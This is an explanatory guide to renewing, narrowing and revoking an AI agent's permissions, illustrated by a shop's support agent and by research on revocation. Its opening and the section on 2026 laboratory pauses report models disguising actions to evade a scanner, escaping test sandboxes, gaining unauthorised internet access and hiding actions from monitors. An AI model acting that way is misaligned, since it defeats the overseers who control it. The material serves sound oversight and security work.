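If an agent's denied attempts fall, the agent may have improved, or it may have found a way round the control. OpenAI describes a model that was blocked by a scanner and then disguised what it was doing so that the scanner wouldn't recognise it. If the shop's blocked refunds drop to zero, Priya should check that the agent hasn't started issuing several smaller refunds instead.

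### How laboratories restored access in 2026

AI laboratories withdrew access from their own agents several times in 2026 and then had to decide when to give it back.

OpenAI paused the limited internal use of its long-running model after the model began working around restrictions. Before restoring access, the company built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember instructions over longer runs. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect and added a monitor that follows each entire session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it.

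OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the safeguards on. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before. OpenAI acknowledges that the model doesn't necessarily try the same thing twice and that the reconstructed environment wasn't perfect. A replay in which nothing went wrong might therefore mean only that the model behaved better that time.

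OpenAI restored limited internal access to the model and reported in July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. It did not disclose how many situations it had replayed, what share of bad actions the safeguards had caught, or what result would have led it to keep the model offline. It also did not give the number of sessions since the model's return, so outsiders can't calculate an upper limit on the rate of serious circumvention from those weeks.

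Anthropic paused outside partners' cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, and briefly paused its internal ones. Before resuming the internal evaluations, it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also moved high-risk tests to stronger isolation and searched recent transcripts for escapes. Models had used some configuration mistakes but had not compromised anything outside the sandbox. Outside evaluations resumed once partners had new rules on isolation, scope and monitoring.

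Anthropic also paused higher-risk environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. By 31 August it had restarted most of this training, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier. Anthropic did not say how many were still paused, or what a review would have to find before an environment could reopen. It was also still investigating why the models had acted as they did, so the evaluations resumed mainly because the environment was safer, with little new evidence that the models were safer too.

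In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. Each one it fixed had to pass a new certification before returning to training.

OpenAI's second withdrawal followed the Hugging Face breach. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company stopped models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. It also reduced standing privileges. In August it was holding back its largest planned training run while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had come at great cost and delayed its research.

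On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training again. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), OpenAI now requires that it be able to prevent unauthorised internet access by a model at any time. To test this, it had teams of AI agents try to break out, and they succeeded by several routes, using previously unknown flaws in other people's software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company fixed what the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI said that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out other routes.

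OpenAI published its account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, had reported several further weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

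OpenAI resumed training without live internet access. Its models now work with stored copies of web pages, and OpenAI says this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those improvements would look like. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before each stage from research to release, and the use of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. At that point, OpenAI was still keeping its most advanced models off the live internet during training.

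## Choosing between renewal, narrowing, replacement and removal

OpenAI's switch to stored web pages is an example of narrowing because the work continued with less access. Priya Shah must make a similar choice for each permission her support agent holds. By late March 2027 she has the activity logs, the monitoring results and her own checks, and she must use them to decide by 1 April.

### The questions in order

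| Question | Answer that settles it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Does the permission have a current purpose, and does a sponsor confirm it? | No | Remove |
| Is there evidence that the work needs it? | No | Remove |
| Could the agent do the work with less access? | Yes | Narrow, then carry on with the smaller permission |
| Is the evidence of safe behaviour good enough for the worst the permission allows? | No | Narrow until it is, or remove if no narrower version would do |
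| Could on-demand access replace it at an acceptable cost? | Yes | Replace |

If the permission gets through all five questions, Priya renews what is left of it until a stated date.

The shop should first check what a permission is for and whether it is still needed, because a phone call and a log search may settle both questions. If the permission has a clear purpose but no sponsor, the shop should look for a sponsor while the warnings are going out, and remove the permission if nobody will take responsibility for it.

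Narrowing a permission comes before judging whether it is safe, because a narrower permission requires evidence about fewer actions. Hundreds of small refunds are decent evidence of how an agent handles small refunds, but little evidence of how it would handle one of £200. If there still isn't enough evidence after narrowing, a person has to do the work.

Narrowing a permission can also mean changing what an action does. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those that change nothing, those that can be exactly reversed, those that someone can only compensate for at some loss, and those with no remedy. Once the agent has acted, even a clever repair can't avoid that loss, so the solution is to redesign the tool beforehand. For example, the shop's deletion tool could hide a customer's record for 30 days before erasing it.

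If Priya can't answer a question yet but the worst the permission allows is tolerable, she can renew the permission for a few weeks and name the person who will get the missing evidence. She should do this only once for any permission, so that short renewals don't become a habit.

### The comparison behind the order

The questions are a quick way of weighing the same two costs as for unanswered requests: C, the cost of lacking a permission until someone can restore it, and H, the expected harm from holding it until the next review. If q is the chance that the shop will need the permission before then, the shop should keep it only if

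$$qC > H$$

Priya can estimate q by asking about purpose and need, and she can use the evidence of safe behaviour to estimate how large H might be. Narrowing lowers H and leaves qC unchanged if the agent keeps everything it uses. On-demand access makes C small, because the agent can have the permission back within minutes, so even a modest H justifies ending the standing permission.

For a permission in daily use, q is 1. Removing it would be pointless if it were restored the next morning, so C is the cost of doing the work some other way until the next review.

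The trade-off is older than AI agents. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) describes managers who have to protect information from misuse while giving employees the access they need to create value. The risk of misuse and the value of access are both hard to measure, but Priya only has to know which is larger, and one is often several times the other.

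### Three permissions in one file

The support agent can read invoices, issue refunds and delete customer records. All the figures here are illustrative.

The agent opened 3,900 invoices in the past 90 days. Priya checks 20 of them at random and finds that in every case the customer was disputing a charge, so the agent did need the invoice. Without the permission, staff would spend about two minutes finding each invoice, which at £20 an hour comes to £2,600 a quarter. The main danger is a leak. She estimates a 0.1% chance of one each quarter, at a cost of £50,000, for an expected harm of £50. The billing system can't limit the agent to the invoices of the customer who wrote in, so she can't narrow the permission, and she renews it. She would have to reconsider if somebody gave the agent a tool for emailing any address, because the chance of a leak might then pass 5%, the point at which the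 expected harm about equals the cost of staff time.

The agent has issued 600 refunds, averaging £40 each, and none are known to be wrongful. Since monitoring catches about 60% of bad refunds, the highest plausible error rate is 0.83%. At that rate, another 600 refunds, which is more than the agent will issue in the next six months, would include about five wrongful ones, costing the shop £200. Staff take about five minutes per refund, or £1.67, so having them handle the same 600 would cost £1,000, and Priya should therefore keep the permission.

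But the £200 estimate assumes that wrongful refunds are of average size, and someone trying to cheat the shop will ask for as much as he can get. Five refunds at the present limit of £200 would cost £1,000 and wipe out the saving. The agent's 212 refunds in the past 90 days were all on domestic orders, and the largest was £64. Limiting the agent to refunds of £80 or less on domestic orders would reduce the cost of five wrongful refunds to at most £400. This would hardly affect its work, because by the rule of three at most about 1.4% of similar refunds should exceed £80, and staff can handle those. She renews the permission with these limits.

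The agent has deleted no customer records in 90 days. From the log, Priya estimates a 14% chance that the shop still needs the permission, and so an 8.6% chance that the need will arise next quarter. If it does, she expects the delay to cost £2,000 in staff time and complaints, so the expected cost of removing the permission is about £173. If the agent keeps the permission, she estimates a 0.2% chance each quarter that it will wipe out the customer database through a mistake or an attack. The loss would be £500,000, so the expected harm is £1,000. Because this is more than £173, she removes the permission. The agent then needs a review every six months instead of every quarter.

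Each row of this table changes one figure and leaves the others alone:

| Permission | Figure | Value used | Decision changes if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Clean uses by the present configuration | 600 | Below about 120 |
| Refunds | Average wrongful refund | £40 | Above £200 |
| Deletion | Chance of need next quarter | 8.6% | Above 50% |
| Deletion | Cost of the delay | £2,000 | Above about £11,600 |
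| Deletion | Chance of losing the database | 0.2% | Below about 0.035% |
| Deletion | Size of the loss | £500,000 | Below about £86,000 |

The refund decision could easily change if there were fewer clean uses. If only 100 still counted after a change of model, the highest plausible error rate would be 5%, and errors in another 600 refunds could cost £1,200, more than paying staff to issue the refunds. Priya could then have the agent draft each refund for a member of staff to approve until the agent had a longer record.

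The deletion decision barely depends on the log. Even at Priya's starting estimate of a 30% chance that the shop needs the permission, the expected cost of lacking it would be only about £377. The decision depends more on the chance of losing the database, which is less certain. Priya would have to reverse her decision if that chance were 0.03% instead of 0.2%, and she can't tell which is right. A clean record alone would support a figure as low as 0.2% only after 1,500 quarters without a loss.

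### Harm that nobody can undo

A 0.2% chance of losing £500,000 has the same expected value as a certain loss of £1,000. Treating them as equal is reasonable for an insurer with thousands of such risks, because its losses average out. But the shop has one customer database and might not survive losing it.

For this kind of harm, the shop needs a fixed limit as well as an average. It might decide that no agent should be able to cause more than £20,000 of unrecoverable loss before a person can step in, however unlikely the loss. The deletion permission breaks that rule whether the true chance is 0.2% or 0.002%, so the shop doesn't need to settle which figure is right. Parkinson and colleagues reach a similar view about their own proposal. Its time limits and budgets restrict how much access an agent has and for how long, but a disclosure can happen in seconds. They would therefore rule out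 authority whose misuse nobody can undo, or require approval for each use.

Limiting each action doesn't guarantee that an organization's total exposure stays within its limit. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the company could tolerate a total exposure of $250,000. When a supplier's prices jumped, all the agents had the same reason to buy at once. Every order passed the checks on individual agents, but the company exceeded its total limit in all 300 runs, with exposure averaging 2.4 times the limit. With ten agents, exposure stayed within the limit, and with 1,000 it reached 48 times the limit.

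The researchers then added a check that kept a running total of the part of each purchase the company was unlikely to recover, and blocked any purchase that would take the total past $250,000. None of the 300 runs exceeded the limit. A simpler safeguard, which stopped all agents once observed losses reached the limit, did worse. When information about losses arrived late, they ended at 2.2 times the limit because the agents had already placed the orders.

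Priya's £80 limit leaves the same gap, so she adds a daily limit of £400. The agent normally refunds about £93 a day, so this leaves room for a busy day. If nobody noticed a fraud over a four-day weekend, she would lose at most £1,600. The payment system has to refuse any refund that would take the day's total over the limit, rather than report it the next morning.

Fixed limits also block legitimate work. In the simulation, the limit on the running total allowed all the routine purchases before the price rise but only 14% of those during it, and some of the refused orders may have been sensible. Similarly, if the shop sold a faulty batch of kettles, genuine refunds would have to wait for staff. Actual losses could still exceed the limit if the system misjudged how much of a purchase the company could recover, or missed that several losses had one cause.

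### The renewal record

Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) recommends documenting each agent's owner, purpose and roles. The record of a renewal should build on those details, so that someone who wasn't there can tell what the reviewer decided and whether the decision still holds. Priya's entry for refunds might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Refund damaged or missing goods without waiting for staff |
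| Evidence and its source | 600 refunds since July 2026, none known to be wrongful (payment log, exported by finance); monitoring caught 30 of 50 planted bad refunds (finance, February 2027); 100 refunds checked at random, none wrongful (Priya Shah) |
| Configuration reviewed | Exact model version, version 14 of the instructions, the three connected tools, and the public inbox as a data source |
| Decision | Narrow |
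| Reasons | Staff would cost £1,000 per 600 refunds; wrongful refunds should cost at most about £400 under the new limit |
| Conditions | £80 per refund, domestic orders only, £400 a day in total; new review if the model, instructions, tools or data sources change |
| Approver | Priya Shah, with the finance director |
| Expiry date | 1 October 2027 |

The source matters because the next reviewer may want to repeat the search. The configuration shows when the evidence has gone out of date, for instance if the agent is on version 19 of its instructions by August. The conditions should be ones that a system can enforce or a person can check, unlike "use with care".

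Removals should be recorded too. Otherwise somebody will ask for the deletion permission again in the autumn, and whoever gets the request won't know why Priya took it away. With the figures, they can check what has changed since then. It would be a major change if a developer had built the 30-day delay into the deletion tool.

### Reasons need independent support

An AI agent can write a fluent justification for any permission it holds, and a stranger can dictate that justification through a prompt injection. Parkinson and colleagues therefore want the explanation shown to an agent's owner to come from facts that a trusted system holds, such as the task, the access requested and what the agent has already handled in that session. The agent's own account may still point to something worth checking, but Priya shouldn't count it as evidence.

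Someone outside the team that benefits from a permission should check that team's judgment. The refund permission saves Priya's support desk about 50 hours of work per 600 refunds, while any losses fall on the shop as a whole, so she may underestimate the risk even if she is honest. She also knows the most about what the agent does, so she should still take part in the review. She confirms the purpose, and finance supplies the payment log and the monitoring test. AWS's *Temporary Elevated Access Management* has a similar rule that a different employee should control and audit a staff member's temporary permissions.

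A small piece of independent evidence can be enough to support a stated reason. If Priya writes that customers often ask for erasure, one search of the inbox will show whether they do. Software can make some of these checks immediately. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's plans for access control. Under these plans, an employee who tries to email data to a personal account might have to give a reason, which the system would compare with the contents of the document. This would catch a crude lie. It would probably miss a false reason that was plausible and fit the document, and agents are good at producing plausible reasons.

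### Replacing a standing permission with on-demand access

On-demand access works best for a permission that the agent rarely needs, that could do serious damage, and whose use can wait a few minutes. In the process AWS describes for employees, a program called a broker sits between the account directory and the protected system. It checks that the employee is eligible for the access, establishes a business reason for this occasion, and grants the access for a limited time. A person can approve the reason, or software can check it, for instance against an open incident. AWS suggests setting a risk threshold based on how powerful the access is and how valuable the resource is, requiring this process above the threshold and leaving standing access in place below it.

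At the shop, the legal team could confirm an erasure request, and the broker could then let the agent delete only that customer's record within the next hour. The agent would never be able to delete the whole database. But the shop gets only about four requests a year, and the legal team could just as easily delete the records itself, so Priya removes the permission.

People can't approve every use of a permission that an agent needs many times a day, so software has to decide. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether a program could work out an agent's permissions from the description of its task. The test used 600 invented tasks at an invented company with six departments. Each task had a list showing which of 15 permissions it required. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks, then had it predict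 the permissions for the other 100.

The full system grants a permission only if the department may hold it, the model predicts that the task requires it, and no rule forbids the resulting combination. Noyan weighted each permission from 1 to 3 by risk and measured the share of the total risk weight that the system withheld, compared with granting all 15 permissions for every task. Department limits alone withheld 27.9%, and adding the model raised this to 84.4%.

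These percentages slightly overstate the system's benefit, partly because few organisations would grant every permission for every task. Even so, the model removed 78.3% of what the department limits left in place. The measure also gives credit for withholding permissions that a task needed. The full system denied at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks, and the model alone did so in 21%. Before the experiments, Noyan had required that a system for real use deny a necessary permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 90%. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, denied a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

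The rules against dangerous combinations made no difference while the model was working. When it was not working, they reduced the risk in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

None of the tasks was an attack, so the experiment doesn't test how the system would perform under attack. The model reads a task description that an attacker may be able to influence, and Noyan accepts that it would grant too much if the description were poisoned. The training and test tasks also came from the same six departments, so the model may have learned patterns specific to them and might do worse in another department. The results justify a trial that logs what the system would have denied while letting the work continue, but they don't yet justify letting it block anything.

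Software can also predict what a user would allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) reports that such a model matched the user's choice 94.4% of the time when it was confident, and 66.9% of the time when it had no record of the user's earlier choices. But the paper also reports that users still grant agents too much access, and a model that copies their choices will do the same.

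### Should standing access disappear?

Some writers want to abolish standing access. AWS's *SEC10-BP05 Pre-provision access* recommends reducing or eliminating long-lived credentials wherever possible. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for credentials that cover only the agent's next action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, argues for authorizing each action separately instead of granting broad trust at the start.

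Noyan makes the best case for replacing standing permissions with permissions set for each task. An agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however capable it is and whatever it has been told. Organisations gave employees permissions by role because nobody had time to set them up again for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and set the permissions in a fraction of a second.

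The drawbacks are easy to underrate. If the shop's agent handled 60 complaints a day and lost a necessary permission in 23% of them, staff would have about 14 more to deal with every day. Checks also take time. Valente and Zalewski describe authorising tens of millions of actions per second, and their design works out as much as possible in advance because so little time is available when a request arrives. The broker can also fail, which stops everything that depends on it. People who approve requests may soon stop reading them. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's figure that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were probably harmless, but someone who has approved 13 in a row isn't well prepared to notice a problem with the fourteenth. Their design would combine related requests, so that in their worked example of an attack the owner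 makes one decision instead of 22.

On the shop's figures, on-demand access makes more sense for deletions than for invoice lookups. If it wrongly refused only 1% of the agent's 3,900 invoice lookups a quarter, and each refusal took staff five minutes to sort out, that would cost £65, slightly more than the £50 of expected harm it could prevent. For deletions, even a 23% chance of a wrongful refusal would add only about £40 to the expected cost of delay, against an expected harm of £1,000. On-demand access wouldn't prevent all of that harm, since the agent could still misuse the permission while it had it, but it would need to prevent only a small part to be worthwhile.

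Zhao and Johnson propose a compromise that lets employees go beyond their normal access when they see a need, with audits and incentives to discourage abuse. The incentives wouldn't restrain an agent, because it doesn't fear audits, but they might influence its sponsor if Priya had to explain each unusual use.

Deciding on each action separately also does not limit what an agent does in total. Surapani and colleagues list limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems.

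All these schemes keep some standing rules about access. Under AWS's scheme, employees are eligible for certain access before they request it, and an organisation grants and revokes that eligibility through its ordinary reviews. Google's design keeps a fixed set of rules underneath the decisions it makes on the spot. In Parkinson and colleagues' proposed scheme, the owner sets limits on what an agent may borrow. If the shop lets its agent request deletion rights on demand, Priya will still have to decide every six months whether the agent should be allowed to request them.

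## Carrying out a removal and confirming it

In late March, Priya Shah decides to remove the support agent's permission to delete customer records. She logs the decision, but the agent can still delete records until a person or a program changes what the customer database will accept. Even after that change, work that began under the old permission may continue.

### What can outlast the decision

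The agent may still hold a token issued before the permission was removed. Many services check only that a token is genuine and hasn't expired, without checking with the issuer that the permission still exists, so the token works until it expires. A database session can last even longer if the database checks permissions only when the session opens.

Scheduled and queued jobs are easy to forget. Suppose that in January a colleague asked the agent to delete closed accounts at the end of the tax year, and the agent scheduled a job for 5 April. The activity log shows no deletions because the job hasn't run yet. If the job runs under the scheduler's own account, removing the agent's permission won't stop it.

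The agent may also have passed some of its work to a sub-agent, a second agent with its own token. Zhou and Zhang point out that a sub-agent can keep working after the first agent has changed its plan, and that a stored copy of data can remain after access to the original ends. A copied API key may last longest because it often has no expiry date.

### Nine days in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra adds a further delay before the removal starts. According to Microsoft, a reviewer's decision has no effect until the review's scheduled end date, even if she submits it on day 1 of a 10-day review. The system applies the decision shortly after that date, unless automatic application is switched off.

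For the timeline below, suppose that the shop shortens Priya's review to 10 days, from 23 March to 1 April, that tokens last an hour, and that the system takes half an hour to apply the results.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 23 March, 10:00 | Priya denies the deletion permission |
| 1 April, 17:00 | The review ends |
| 1 April, 17:29 | The agent gets its last token with the permission |
| 1 April, 17:30 | The system removes the permission |
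| 1 April, 18:29 | The last token expires |

The agent can still delete records for more than nine days after Priya decided that it shouldn't. The token accounts for only one hour of that, so shorter tokens would hardly help. On her estimate of £1,000 of expected harm a quarter, the delay costs about £100. She could instead ask an administrator to remove the permission by hand on 23 March. Entra lists access as it stood when the review began, so the item would still appear in the review and her denial would remain on record.

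Some removals fail even after the end date. Entra can't change the membership of mail-enabled groups, or of groups that it copies from a directory on the organisation's own servers. It also doesn't remove nested memberships. If the support agent belongs to a group called "Support tools", which in turn belongs to "Record administrators", denying the agent's access to the second group leaves it in the first, and it can still delete records. Similarly, if a reviewer denies access to an application that the agent reaches through a group, the agent stays in the group and keeps its access. Microsoft describes these cases for users, but an agent's group memberships probably behave the same way. After each review, somebody should look for denials that the system couldn't apply and change those memberships by hand.

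### The steps in order

When there is no emergency, the administrator should first stop the agent from getting new tokens, because otherwise it could replace each revoked token within seconds. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that disabling an agent identity stops it from receiving tokens but keeps the identity and its details. Disabling the identity would also end the agent's invoice lookups, so to remove only the deletion permission, the administrator takes away just the role that grants it.

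The next step is to revoke the tokens and keys the agent already has. Surapani and colleagues describe the revocation of fixed API keys as manual and irregular, while the credentials that identify a running program are usually short-lived and easy to replace. Revoking OAuth tokens depends on how the organisation has set up its systems. If the database doesn't check for revoked tokens, the administrator can block the agent in the database itself or wait for the last token to expire. Cancelling a shared key takes more planning. The support and returns agents use the same key for the payment tool, so the shop would have to give the returns agent its own key before cancelling the shared one.

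The next step is to deal with work already under way. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) describes a coordinated shutdown for AI systems under test, and much of it applies to removing a permission. The organisation keeps a record of the tasks each agent starts, schedules or delegates, and of the permissions those tasks use. The agents can't alter this record. A shutdown program uses it to cancel running and waiting tasks, turn off schedules and revoke access. The program also disables saved instructions that could restart the work. If a standby task starts whenever the agent stops responding, the program has to disable that task before stopping the agent.

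At the shop, such a record would show the job scheduled for 5 April. If the record has gaps, the shutdown may miss some tasks or interrupt unrelated ones. Lu proposes this design but does not report testing it.

Sub-agents should lose the authority they got from the support agent, but they may have other authority that is still valid. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a research system that withdraws one link in a chain of delegation and lets a shared agent keep its access as long as another, independent authorisation supports it. For example, a records agent that deletes records for both the support agent and the legal team should now refuse the support agent's requests but continue to accept the legal team's. If every deletion needs authority from both, it should stop deleting records.

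The administrator can then delete the grant on both sides of the integration, because the shop's own directory often holds one record, such as a role or a consent, and the connected service another, such as a user account or a key. The service may still accept the key if only the directory entry is deleted, and deleting only the key may leave a consent that lets the agent reconnect without anyone's approval.

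After the last token has expired, somebody other than the administrator should use the agent's credentials to try to delete a dummy record by every route the agent could have used. Asking the agent to do it is a weaker test, because the agent might decline without contacting the database. The database should refuse the call for lack of permission. An error such as "record not found" doesn't show that the permission is gone, since a call for a real record might succeed. The tester should also look up an invoice to check that the removal hasn't taken away too much.

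For the next few weeks, the shop should set an alert for denied deletions and a more urgent one for any that succeed. Someone has to trace each denied call, because it may come from a forgotten job or from work that still needs the permission. An absence of calls is weaker evidence about whether the agent still needs the permission. An agent that needs to delete a record about every 91 days has a 72% chance of not trying in a 30-day period.

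The administrator should wait until then to permanently delete the suspended permission and its credentials. Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent (registered, active, suspended and retired) so that nobody confuses revoking its authority with deleting its records. The shop should likewise keep the records when it removes a single permission, because it may later have to explain a deletion the agent made in February.

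### Cutting off at once or letting work finish

The reason for the removal usually determines how fast it should be. The shop can let the agent finish what it has started if the work no longer requires the permission, but should remove the permission immediately if it no longer trusts the agent with it. *Agent Decommissioning*, a playbook for retiring agents, similarly calls for immediate suspension after a compliance violation or a security incident, and a standard process after a business decision.

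If the shop cuts the agent off after it has sent a refund but before it has recorded the payment, staff may not know whether the customer has the money. Zhou and Zhang warn that retrying an action whose outcome is unknown can repeat it, so the customer might get two refunds. The shop can avoid this by giving the agent no new complaints, allowing it 15 minutes to finish the current ones and passing the rest to staff.

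Those 15 minutes are too long if a stranger has taken control of the agent. The agent could reach its £400 daily refund limit in that time, whereas staff could probably sort out a half-finished refund in ten minutes. Lu's rule for unsafe activity is to stop it first and check afterwards what is still running.

The fraud agent is harder to remove, because the shop can't let suspicious orders through. Lu says that if a service has to keep going, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. If the shop has no replacement and suspects that an attacker controls the agent, it could stop all shipments until staff take over the checks.

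An organisation should make these choices before an incident. Saul (2026), who runs AWS's incident response team for customers, advises listing an AI system's roles, keys and delegation tokens beforehand. He also recommends a decision tree showing what the organisation can isolate without breaking live services and the consequences of doing nothing.

For a wider emergency, Microsoft offers a temporary hold, using policies that block new tokens for every agent identity in the organisation. It advises running the policies in report-only mode first, which shows whom they would affect without blocking anyone. The shop should do that in a quiet week, because it won't have time during an attack. Agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may not have agent identities, and the hold would probably miss any that don't. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may lead teams to build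 agents under ordinary application accounts, where they are harder to recognise.

### When a revocation is complete

A refused test call shows that one route is closed, but Priya wants to know when all of them are. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a definition that covers every place where an action under the original authorisation, called the root, could take effect. Under this definition, revocation is complete when each place refuses the old authorisation and the organisation has accounted for all the relevant work that place accepted before it began refusing.

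Under this definition, a revocation can be complete while the agent is still working under other permissions, and nobody has to undo what the agent has already done. For example, Priya could complete the revocation while the agent goes on reading invoices, and any record it had already deleted would stay deleted.

Zhu and Wang argue that the usual signs of a successful stop fall short of this:

| What the administrator sees | What may still act |
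|---|---|
| A service accepts the request to cancel | Work already handed on, and actions the service has already prepared |
| The agent's program has ended | Remote tasks, keys and scheduled jobs |
| The issuer has revoked the token | Other tokens derived from it, and jobs a service has already accepted |
| One service has nothing left to do | Messages on their way from that service to another |

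Their method starts by permanently recording that the old authorisation has ended, after which nobody can issue new authority under it. Each service then sets up a "fence", a check that refuses the old authorisation at the point where an action would take effect. The service also reports what it accepted before setting up the fence and what became of each item. Finally, a program compares, item by item, the work that services sent one another with the work they received or rejected. Without this comparison, two services could each correctly report having no work left while a job was still in transit between them.

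The result is "quiescent" (the removal is complete), "not quiescent" (some work can still act) or "indeterminate" (the evidence is missing or contradictory). Missing evidence never counts as success, however long the organisation waits.

Zhu and Wang tested the method in 17 cases on a local system. The most useful ones compared three ways of stopping an action that a worker program had already scheduled:

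| What the controller did | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 | The action went through in both, after the worker had confirmed the cancellation |
| Cancelled the task and ended the authorisation at its source | 1 | The action went through |
| Did both and set up a fence at the destination | 2 | The destination refused the action in both |

In every run, the action was scheduled before the controller intervened, so the comparison shows that the fence caused the difference in outcomes. The fence also worked after a restart and against a program that had started before the authorisation ended. In both cases with missing evidence, the system correctly returned "indeterminate". All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checking program reached the same result in every case and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately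 altered.

These tests support the method's logic but don't show that it would work with commercial services, because the actions were harmless entries in a local file and no outside provider took part. Zhu and Wang also prove that the method never wrongly reports a revocation as complete. But the proof assumes, among other things, that every relevant action has to pass a fence and that the organisation's list of services is complete, so it doesn't cover an organisation that has forgotten a key.

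They also show that some revocations cannot be confirmed. Suppose an outside service can neither list its waiting jobs nor block them. No amount of checking by the shop can then reveal whether the service still has a delayed deletion waiting. Priya should record the removal as unconfirmed and ask the supplier to check. It would be better to ask whether the service can list or block waiting jobs before connecting an agent to it.

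*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) also supports the case for a check outside the agent's own software. Khan tested six widely used open-source agent frameworks and found that in all six, an action could still take effect after a cancellation. A separate gate that every action had to pass blocked all the failures in the tests. Khan doesn't estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use.

Zhu and Wang also cite a technical note by Moon Lee on decommissioning agents, *From Revocation to Closure* (2026). They say it describes how to check evidence about a retired agent's authority, running work, commitments and operational state against stated criteria. Their own method carries out the revocation and collects the evidence, which a checker like Lee's could examine. The four headings make a reasonable checklist even without such software. Under commitments, for instance, Priya might look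 for customers whose data the agent has promised to erase.

### Undoing a wrong removal

Some removals will be mistakes, so the shop should make sure it can reverse a suspension. Somebody should practise suspending and restoring a harmless permission, and note how long it takes and who has to be there. According to Entra Diff, a sponsor like Priya can disable or delete an agent in Entra but can't re-enable or restore it, so the practice run should include an owner or an administrator.

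Restoration should have two time limits. The shop might allow quick restoration for 30 days after a suspension and require an ordinary new request after that. The restored permission should also expire soon, say after 14 days, or an urgent exception could become another standing permission that nobody has properly reviewed.

Even quick restoration should involve a fresh decision. If the shop switched the old authorisation back on, a forgotten job or a copied key might start working again too. In Zhu and Wang's method, an ended authorisation never becomes active again, and any later access needs a new grant. Lu similarly requires a checked configuration before a restart, and a review of any saved instructions or data the agent will reuse.

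A fresh decision can still be quick. Suppose that on 20 April a news story about data breaches leads 50 customers to ask the shop to erase their records, and the legal team can't keep up. Priya states what the agent has to do, for how long, and whether its model, instructions or tools have changed since the removal. The finance director could then let the agent use a new credential for 14 days to delete only the records that the legal team has confirmed. That would deal with the backlog without restoring the agent's power to delete every record.

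Quick restoration shouldn't be available if the shop removed the permission because the agent misused it. In that case, the approver first needs to see what the shop has fixed and how the agent performed in new tests.

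## Checking whether reviews are real decisions

Priya Shah spent several days on her renewal of the refund permission. In the access system, her approval is one of hundreds and looks the same as one a colleague clicked through between meetings. Approving renewals without examining them is called rubber-stamping. It leaves unneeded permissions in force, with a record suggesting that somebody checked them. A manager or auditor can't detect rubber-stamping by counting approvals, because most of the permissions may deserve approval.

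### Why reviewers approve without looking

*To Authorize or Not Authorize* (Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov, 2014) used interviews to study access reviews and found problems including the number of items, technical complexity, how often reviews happen, human error and exceptional cases. A head of support who sees an entry called "PAY_TXN_RW_02", with no description and no record of use, has no grounds for removing it. If there are 200 such entries, she is unlikely to phone someone about each one.

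Reviewers also risk less blame by approving. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024) write in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* that the reviewer alone is responsible for a wrong removal, but shares responsibility for a wrong approval with everyone who approved the permission earlier. Priya may therefore find it safer to approve a permission even when she suspects nobody needs it.

Requiring reviewers to give a written reason doesn't necessarily help. An account-management expert at an insurance company told Baumer and colleagues that his organisation once required a note for each permission, and one reviewer typed question marks into every box.

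### How much reviewers miss

*Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* (Kern, 2026) reprints a 2021 study by Kern and three colleagues. They studied a quarterly review of employees' access at a large European company, in which 855 reviewers had 71,464 decisions to make. The reviewers kept 93.9% of the permissions, removed 1.2% and gave no answer on 4.8%.

Ten experts interviewed by Baumer and colleagues estimated that, on average, 22.8% of access in medium and large organisations is excessive. If that were true of this company, about 16,300 of the permissions would have been excessive, and the 887 that reviewers removed would be at most about 5% of them. But the estimate is an opinion about organisations in general. This company reviewed access every quarter, so earlier reviews may have already removed much of the excess.

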